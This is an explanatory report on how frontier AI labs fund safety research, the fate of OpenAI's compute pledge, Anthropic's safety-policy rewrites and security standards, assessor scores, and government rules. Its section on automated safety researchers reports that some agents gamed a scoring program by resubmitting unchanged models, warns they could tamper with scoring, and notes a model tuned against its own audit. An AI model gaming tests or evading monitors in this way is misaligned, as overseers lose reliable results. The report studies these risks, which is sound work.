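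The definition of safety research matters as much as the unit. Training a model to admit what it doesn't know makes it less likely to mislead someone, but also makes it a better product, so a lab could count the work as either safety or product research. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 paper from AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, predicts that most research will be a mixture of the two. A lab also has to decide whether to count the everyday monitoring of its AI agents, which can use a lot of compute without producing any new findings. The production engineers OpenAI moved to security work in August 2026 don't add to its safety research.

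### A third of the budget and a fifth of the chips

The best-known demand comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many co-authors published in *Science* the following year. They asked large technology firms and government funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The list includes tools against AI-enabled influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks, so a company could meet part of the target with work that a stricter definition of safety research would exclude.

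Bengio and his co-authors described a third for safety as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The two are comparable only if capability research also gets about a third and the rest goes to something else, such as product development. If a lab splits its whole research budget between safety and capability, giving safety a third leaves twice as much for capability.

OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve within four years the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem "over the next four years". The new team was its main bet for solving the problem, but it expected many other teams to contribute, so the compute was not promised to the Superalignment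 team alone.

### What became of the pledge

OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute, without specifying which total.

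After resigning in May 2024, Leike supported part of this account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and lost his influence when Altman returned. One source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources thought nobody on the team except Sutskever had the standing to argue for its compute allocation, so the public commitment seems to have depended largely on his position at the company.

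OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people, folding them into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Goldman (2024). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They may have been sincere, but with the staff spread across the company, outsiders could no longer ask about a single team's resources. More researchers left that summer, including John Schulman, a co-founder, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who now works at Anthropic (Fortune, 2024).

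Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how you read it. According to one of Kahn's sources, the company never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, it has until July 2027 to keep the promise, and it could also count work by other teams. I doubt many people read the announcement that way in 2023.

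 Disbanding the team also makes a late rush of compute unlikely, but the wording leaves the possibility open.

### Why a pledge needs a denominator

The words "to date" tied OpenAI's promise to the compute it had in July 2023, and labs' compute grows very quickly. The table shows how such a promise shrinks as a share of total compute at a lab whose total doubles every year.

| Years after the pledge | Total compute | 20% of the starting stock | Its share of the total | 20% of the current total |
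|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 80 |
| 3 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 160 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% | 320 |

After four years, a lab that had promised safety research a fifth of whatever compute it had at the time would owe 16 times as much as one that had promised a fifth of its starting stock (20 units). If compute grows smoothly and safety researchers have all 20 units throughout the four years, they get about 3.7% of the lab's total compute over that period. If they get 5 units each year instead, their share is less than 1%.

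OpenAI has grown faster than the lab in the table. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, 20% of the starting stock shrinks to about 0.25% of the total after four years. Such a promise is therefore hardest to keep in the first year, when the chips have to come from projects already under way. OpenAI's managers were refusing the team's requests during that period.

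### What is known about current shares

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a figure for the share of compute used for safety work. In the week of 13–20 July, that share was about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% for AI-driven research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers these estimates conservative. Anthropic warned that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

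A single week is a small sample. If a large training run had started that Monday, the safety share would have fallen even if safety researchers had kept the same number of chips. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the figure also comes from best-effort labels on the lab's computing jobs.

The 6% to 12% of compute that Anthropic put into safety monitoring is a share of its research compute. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by Ghaffary, described it as a share of the company's "computing resources", which a reader could easily take to mean everything the company runs. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research used all of that 73% and the July week was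 typical, 6% of research compute would be about 4.4% of total compute. Based on the company's second-quarter compute bill of $5.56 billion, that is very roughly $240 million a quarter.

Comparable detail about OpenAI is harder to find. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these figures don't separate safety from other research. None of Anthropic's three measurements counts staff. Anthropic has suggested that other labs publish the same measurements regularly.

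Publications are easier to count but probably the least informative measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The count leaves out Meta and xAI. It acknowledges that a blog post and a paper aren't equivalent, and that Anthropic's product teams may simply be publishing more. OpenAI's posts span about ten years, at roughly six a year, so two or three posts can noticeably change its share. A lab that becomes more secretive about its training methods will also seem to care more about safety, because it publishes less of everything else.

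### Automated safety researchers

Counting staff may matter less in future, because AI models have begun to do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well models do this research on ten known failings, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Anthropic employs Kirchner and ran the fellowship that Chen was on, so it has some interest in the result.

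For each failing, five automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The researchers shared their results, so each could build on the others' findings. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

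A separate program scored each trained model on three to five public tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these results, which rewards methods that raise the score on every test. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score about 25%, but it would score zero if it closed none of the gap on the third. The program also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

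The best-scoring method for each of the ten failings also beat the untrained model on a test that the automated researchers didn't know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also persisted in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours, and together they contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failings. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The search took 8.6 hours on the four failings where a human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

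The contest favored the machines, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing its score. The automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it reflects some luck. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might also have produced better ideas. The result is stronger evidence that machines can cheaply try many plausible methods than that their ideas are better than people's.

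Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, excluding the cost of the chips used for training. One human researcher would be paid $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failings, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on that audit, so the comparison probably makes its version look better than it is.

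A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating by the automated researchers among 1,601 methods. In most, they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

If this approach holds up, a lab could make progress on familiar, measurable failings with a small share of its compute. The approach would help much less with failings that nobody has a test for, or that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues expect that safety may improve more slowly than capability in such cases, because feedback takes longer. Labs can automate capability research too, so automating safety research doesn't by itself close the gap between safety and capability.

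### A fixed share or a response to danger

Requiring a fixed share of compute is attractive because an auditor can check it without judging how dangerous a model is. AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could eventually require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability work. The safety minimum would start at about 5%. On the rough calculation above, Anthropic's July figure was just below that starting minimum and about a sixth of the eventual 25%.

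To avoid arguments over what counts as safety, the lab would have to publish the results and most of the code from research done with this compute. A company that used the compute for capability research would then be giving its discoveries to competitors. But a lab trying to protect its algorithmic secrets can't publish everything. AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and admits that researchers who avoid the lab's best code may do less useful work.

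A larger share also brings diminishing returns. In Gan's economic model, half of what a lab learns about safety comes without dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Under those assumptions, doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20% speeds it up by half.

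The timing of safety research also matters. Gan starts from an AI Futures Project scenario with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Taking a constant 14.8% share from customers for safety cuts this to about 58%. Starting with a 25.8% share and later dropping to 5% takes the same total from customers but cuts the chance to about 52%, because what is learned early reduces all the later danger. These percentages follow from assumed risks and aren't forecasts, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers.

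AI Futures Project puts more weight on the later stages, when progress is most dangerous and more capable AIs can help with the research. The disagreement depends largely on how quickly safety research becomes more productive as models improve. Gan's main case assumes that productivity doesn't rise, and he notes that a fast enough rise would weaken the argument for spending early. The automated researchers are some evidence of such a rise, at least for failings with good tests. That would favour using early effort on the problems that still lack good tests.

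The main alternative is to tie effort to capability thresholds, so that a lab does more as its models become more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that testing whether a model has crossed a threshold might cost OpenAI $25 million, a thousandth or less of the likely cost of training GPT-6. Thresholds suit safeguards that a lab already knows how to build better than they suit research, which can take years, because a model may cross the next threshold before the research is finished. OpenAI began planning for models with "High" cyber abilities in November 2025 and rated a model "Critical" ten months later.

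A lab could also base its safety effort on which problems remain unsolved. Under AI Futures Project's preferred system, independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would cap that risk, perhaps at around 1% a month. Companies would then have a reason to spend on whatever reduced the risk most, including slower but safer designs. But the assessors could be wrong or give in to pressure from the companies, and a limit on near-term risk may do little to encourage research whose benefits come years later.

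Combining a modest minimum for long-term research with thresholds for safeguards would avoid the worst weaknesses of each. The minimum doesn't need to be exact. Gan tested constant shares chosen before anyone knew how well safety research would work. At his main budget, they raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with an informed choice. When safety work also advanced capability, they raised it by as much as 5.9 points. A regulator setting a minimum would therefore learn more from checking how much of a lab's safety research also makes its models more capable than from trying to predict how productive that research will be.

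## What the labs promised in their own safety policies, and what they kept

Most of a frontier lab's public promises about security are in its safety framework, a policy stating which safeguards the lab will have in place at each level of model capability. The lab writes this policy itself and can change it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

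### How a safety framework works

The lab first names a danger, such as someone using its model to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become serious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help a person with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The lab tests new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the lab needs filters and monitoring to stop customers from misusing the model, and security to stop thieves from copying the weights.

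*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a pair of measurements. When a measure of danger passes a set level, a measure of protection must also reach a set level, and if it can't, the lab should pause. Suppose a lab requires SL3 security for any model that can solve at least 60 of 100 hard virology problems. A model that solves 63 then has to wait until that security is ready.

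The lab may have set the threshold too high, or its testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, but it thought there was little risk that it had badly underestimated a model.

Labs also need a safety margin, because a model can become dangerous between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. The company dropped the figure a year later because it had concluded that nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to justify a precise number.

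### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights, and to limit access to people whose jobs required it. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments did not require any company to specify what kind of attacker it could stop, meet a deadline or let anyone inspect the result, so it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking them.

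At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies repeated the promise about weights. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they promised not to develop or deploy it. A few other companies joined them later.

Publishing a safety framework was the easiest part of the commitment to keep and the easiest for outsiders to check. Stelling and colleagues found twelve published frameworks and listed six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitment nor published a framework.

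### What five labs promise about security

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

| Lab and date of policy | What triggers the promise | Protection promised | Attackers left out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | At least its present ASL-3 protections | States using novel techniques; insiders who can reach the weights or whom a state controls | Anthropic; outsiders review its procedures about once a year, and some risk reports |
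| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Security controls to a "High" standard; at "Critical", a halt to development until it has specified stricter ones | None named | An internal advisory group and a board committee; outside security audits |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level", for example in weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | Recommends about SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for AI research | At SL2, criminal syndicates, hostile insiders and states | Google's internal governance bodies |
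| Meta, February 2025 | A "high" or "critical" risk rating for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons | Access for a small team only, with protection against hacking and theft | None named | Meta's own managers |
| xAI, August 2025 | None; the promise applies generally | Enough security to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | States | Mainly xAI |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI indicate how strong an attacker they aim to defend against, so an assessor with access could find that they had fallen short. OpenAI and Meta do not specify an attacker, which makes a failure harder to demonstrate. None of the five firmly promises to protect today's models from a determined state.

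Several of the promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations whose value depends on the rest of the industry following them. OpenAI has since added requirements, such as a safety review before a model moves to its next stage.

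### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the insiders it covers

Anthropic is the easiest lab to follow over time because it has published past versions of its policy and a log of the changes. In October 2024 it described ASL-3, the security it was planning for models that crossed its next thresholds. Employees would have different clearance levels, and researchers would work through tools that didn't expose the weights. Intruders might come across fake weights that set off an alarm. The company also planned regular sweeps for hidden listening devices.

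On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote that defined which attackers the standard covered. Before then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a foreign government's control. The amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders broadly enough to include engineers who work with the weights, so the standard no longer covers an engineer who decides on his own to sell a copy of them.

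Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the policy's change log. The weapons danger behind ASL-3 requires large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights would therefore not change the risk much. For the threshold about AI research, the main worry was that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

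This reasoning works if an employee sells the weights to one careful buyer with no interest in weapons. It is weak if the employee posts them online, because everyone who downloads them gets a model without safeguards, and Anthropic can't fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak. The reasoning also doesn't address theft by a rival state, which is what governments worry about most.

Eight days after the change, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule that out and chose to bear the expense anyway. The footnote's timing looks suspicious because it narrowed the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it. But Anthropic would probably have made the change at about the same time if it were acting in good faith, because engineers facing a deadline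 have to decide exactly whom they can stop.

It is only partly known whether the company then kept the narrower promise. The filters against weapons misuse are a main part of ASL-3, but outside contractors worked without them until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself more than a year after ASL-3 took effect, and until then an outsider reading the policy had no way to find out.

### The February 2026 rewrite

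Anthropic used to describe its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2025 versions also barred the company from storing a model that had crossed the threshold unless it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include maintaining ASL-3. Security at about SL4, which its earlier policy had reserved for more dangerous models, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". Williams and Freund point out that the company did not lower any safeguard it already had.

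Anthropic also dropped a commitment that it might soon have had to meet. On 10 February it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required it to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed both the threshold and the requirement, though it still publishes a good deal of similar analysis.

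In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but not "hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covers unreleased models as well as public ones and rates all four dangers it examines as low or very low.

The report distinguishes between marginal risk, the danger Anthropic's models add to that from other developers' models, and absolute risk, the danger if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The distinction matters because a lab can nearly always say its marginal risk is small when its rivals have similar models. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of its directors, must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on that argument.

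Anthropic must still delay a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Several labs are close together and some are more careful than others, so the most likely situation is neither of these. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

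### Reasons for the rewrite and objections to it

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

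Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger enormous costs.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The text of the earlier versions supports him. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception, which applied if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

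But the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was firm. A commenter on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always presented the policy to him as an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, raises the question of how far Anthropic benefited from people who relied on its promises, such as employees who may have joined because of the policy. The change also fits badly with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to stop if it couldn't keep risks below its thresholds.

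Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the pledge and pause, keep it but use the exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the last because they thought a promise the company won't keep is worse than none. Still, they worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a dangerous model, and that other labs would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

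They also suggested promises that Anthropic could have kept regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. This weakens the case for the rewrite somewhat. Competition explains why a lab can't promise an open-ended pause, but a fixed minimum number of staff would cost a known and fairly small amount.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an early test of the rewrite. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years of progress in one would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

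In August 2026 Anthropic estimated its acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself.

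Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required protection against theft by states, roughly SL4, for an AI that dramatically accelerated research. The current policy calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, AI that searches those logs for threats, and outside review of Anthropic's reports. It doesn't require SL4. Anthropic has roughly reached the point at which its old policy required security against states, but the December press reports put its actual security at or just below SL3. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic has revised the definition of that threshold several times, and the old version referred to what a model could do.

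The episode also supports one of Anthropic's arguments. A company facing a costly and perhaps impossible security requirement might well have found reasons to wait another year before declaring the threshold met, since 1.97 is below 2. Anthropic declared it met on the basis of a forecast, which its policy treats as sufficient. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so readers had to find the news in a long financial filing.

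Outsiders cannot check the forecast either. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's published findings and that this made them harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs accelerate.

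Anthropic has met some of its own goals since the rewrite. It reported in April that it had launched its planned security research projects. In October, nearly three months before the deadline, it announced that an automated system had become at least as good as the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its weapons filters (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). The company itself judged whether it had met these goals, and neither result shows that its weights are safer from theft today.

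### What independent assessors found

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how much the twelve published frameworks commit the companies to do. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave initial scores from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two more reviewed them. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, measuring them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

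| Company | Overall | Finding risks | Measuring risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

These scores are low, but the scale is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry won't match one with decades of practice. A better comparison is with what the companies have already shown to be possible. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best promises add up to 75%. Companies can't easily blame immature technology for that gap, because appointing a senior risk officer or involving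 internal auditors doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy and does not apply to the 2026 rewrite, which drops some firm promises but adds reports and outside review.

A 2025 study by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the commitment most relevant to national security, the average was only 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it, having published no evidence two years later that they had kept it.

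The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses a wider range of evidence for its AI Safety Index, including companies' research, governance and survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The index ranks Google DeepMind clearly above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. They explain that they looked only at promises, and that Google DeepMind's framework left more to the company's discretion.

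### What scores based on documents can't show

A company with excellent security could have scored zero on model weights in the White House study if it published nothing. Some secrecy about defences is reasonable, so the 17% figure is much better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security. But a lab could publish its auditor's name, the date of its last inspection and the class of attacker it tested against without helping a thief much.

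The opposite error is probably more dangerous, because a well-written policy can hide poor practice. Stelling and colleagues could tell whether a company had set a threshold but not whether the threshold was too high. They could credit a promise of outside auditing without knowing whether the auditor was competent. Anthropic's policy got the highest mark of the twelve for reducing risks, though its filters weren't running for tens of thousands of contractors.

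Outsiders can sometimes see when a lab breaks a promise. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing them. A draft of its safety framework also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, omitted those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues could identify the change because xAI had published the draft, but outsiders can't make that comparison when a lab changes an internal rule.

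### Do promises weaken when they begin to cost?

Competition offers a simple explanation for the pattern in these cases. Strict security slows a lab's research, because staff wait for access and can't use convenient tools. A rival that avoids these delays pulls ahead and wins customers, investors and researchers. A promise places almost no burden on a lab while the threshold is years away, but the burden grows heavy as models approach it. The lab can rewrite its own promise, and it will be most tempted to do so just when the promise would begin to protect anyone.

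The strength of the argument depends on how much security slows a lab down. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of a competitor that spends nothing on security. If precautions slow the lab's research by 10%, it loses about five weeks a year, and the lead lasts more than three years. If working on an isolated network slows its research by half, the lead is gone in eight months. Labs may therefore accept SL3 fairly willingly but resist SL4.

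Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might slow its models' progress relative to rivals without similar limits, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Companies list even remote risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

Other changes in Anthropic's log fit the argument. In October 2024 it removed protection against distillation from the standard for its less capable models, explaining that those models weren't yet dangerous. In March 2025, two months before ASL-3 took effect, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Each change has a defensible explanation, and people do learn what is wrong with a rule when they try to apply it. But if that were the only reason for the changes, some of the expensive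 promises should have become stricter too. The changes that strengthened the policy mostly concern reports, reviews and oversight, which cost far less than security against a state.

Promises to share risk reports with staff can conflict with security. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show the full risk report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show it to at least 200 employees. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew, and limiting access follows the need-to-know principle, but fewer employees can now notice an error or a misleading omission.

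Labs have sometimes made sacrifices for safety without being forced to. By its own account, Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022 and held it back for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's caution was real and required a sacrifice, but it did not prevent the race. Anthropic's early adoption of ASL-3 is a better example because the company took on the expense before it was sure it had to. Labs also made sacrifices when they paused training and withheld releases in 2026, though most of these decisions followed public failures.

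In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also improve safety. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. In 2026 the company unilaterally committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, and he says they have started work.

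The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence for this "Race to the Top", although the Seoul summit also pushed companies to publish them. The low scores suggest that labs copied the frameworks' format more readily than their expensive parts. Competition for staff is likely to improve visible practices first, because recruits can see whether a company has a framework or invites evaluators in, but not whether it could protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

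Competition also gives labs a selfish reason to invest in security, because a lab that loses its methods to a corporate spy has paid for its rival's research. This helps explain why labs promise protection against criminals and corporate spies but make few firm promises about states. A foreign agency that steals a model and uses it secretly may never take a customer from the lab, and the harm falls mostly on other people. Companies usually spend too little on preventing harm to others unless someone makes them.

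Anthropic similarly writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties, perhaps under national regulation, to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. Williams and Freund agree with this reasoning but complain that Anthropic hasn't pushed for such rules as hard as its argument implies it should.

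## What governments require, restrict and offer

Governments have begun to do some of the outside checking that Anthropic recommends, using very different tools. Laws can require labs to protect their model weights, export orders can stop them from releasing a model, and investigators can penalise them after something goes wrong. Intelligence agencies can also offer help that companies cannot buy. The table compares the main measures as of early December 2026.

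| Measure | What a lab has to do | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Secure its most capable models and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency office takes reports; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
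| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing compulsory; it can give agencies early access to a new model | National security agencies | No penalty |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 2026 | Nothing compulsory, unless it sells to security agencies | The agencies that buy from it | Possible loss of those contracts |
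| White House Accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and form a board committee | The auditor and the board | No legal penalty |

### Europe's duty to secure the model

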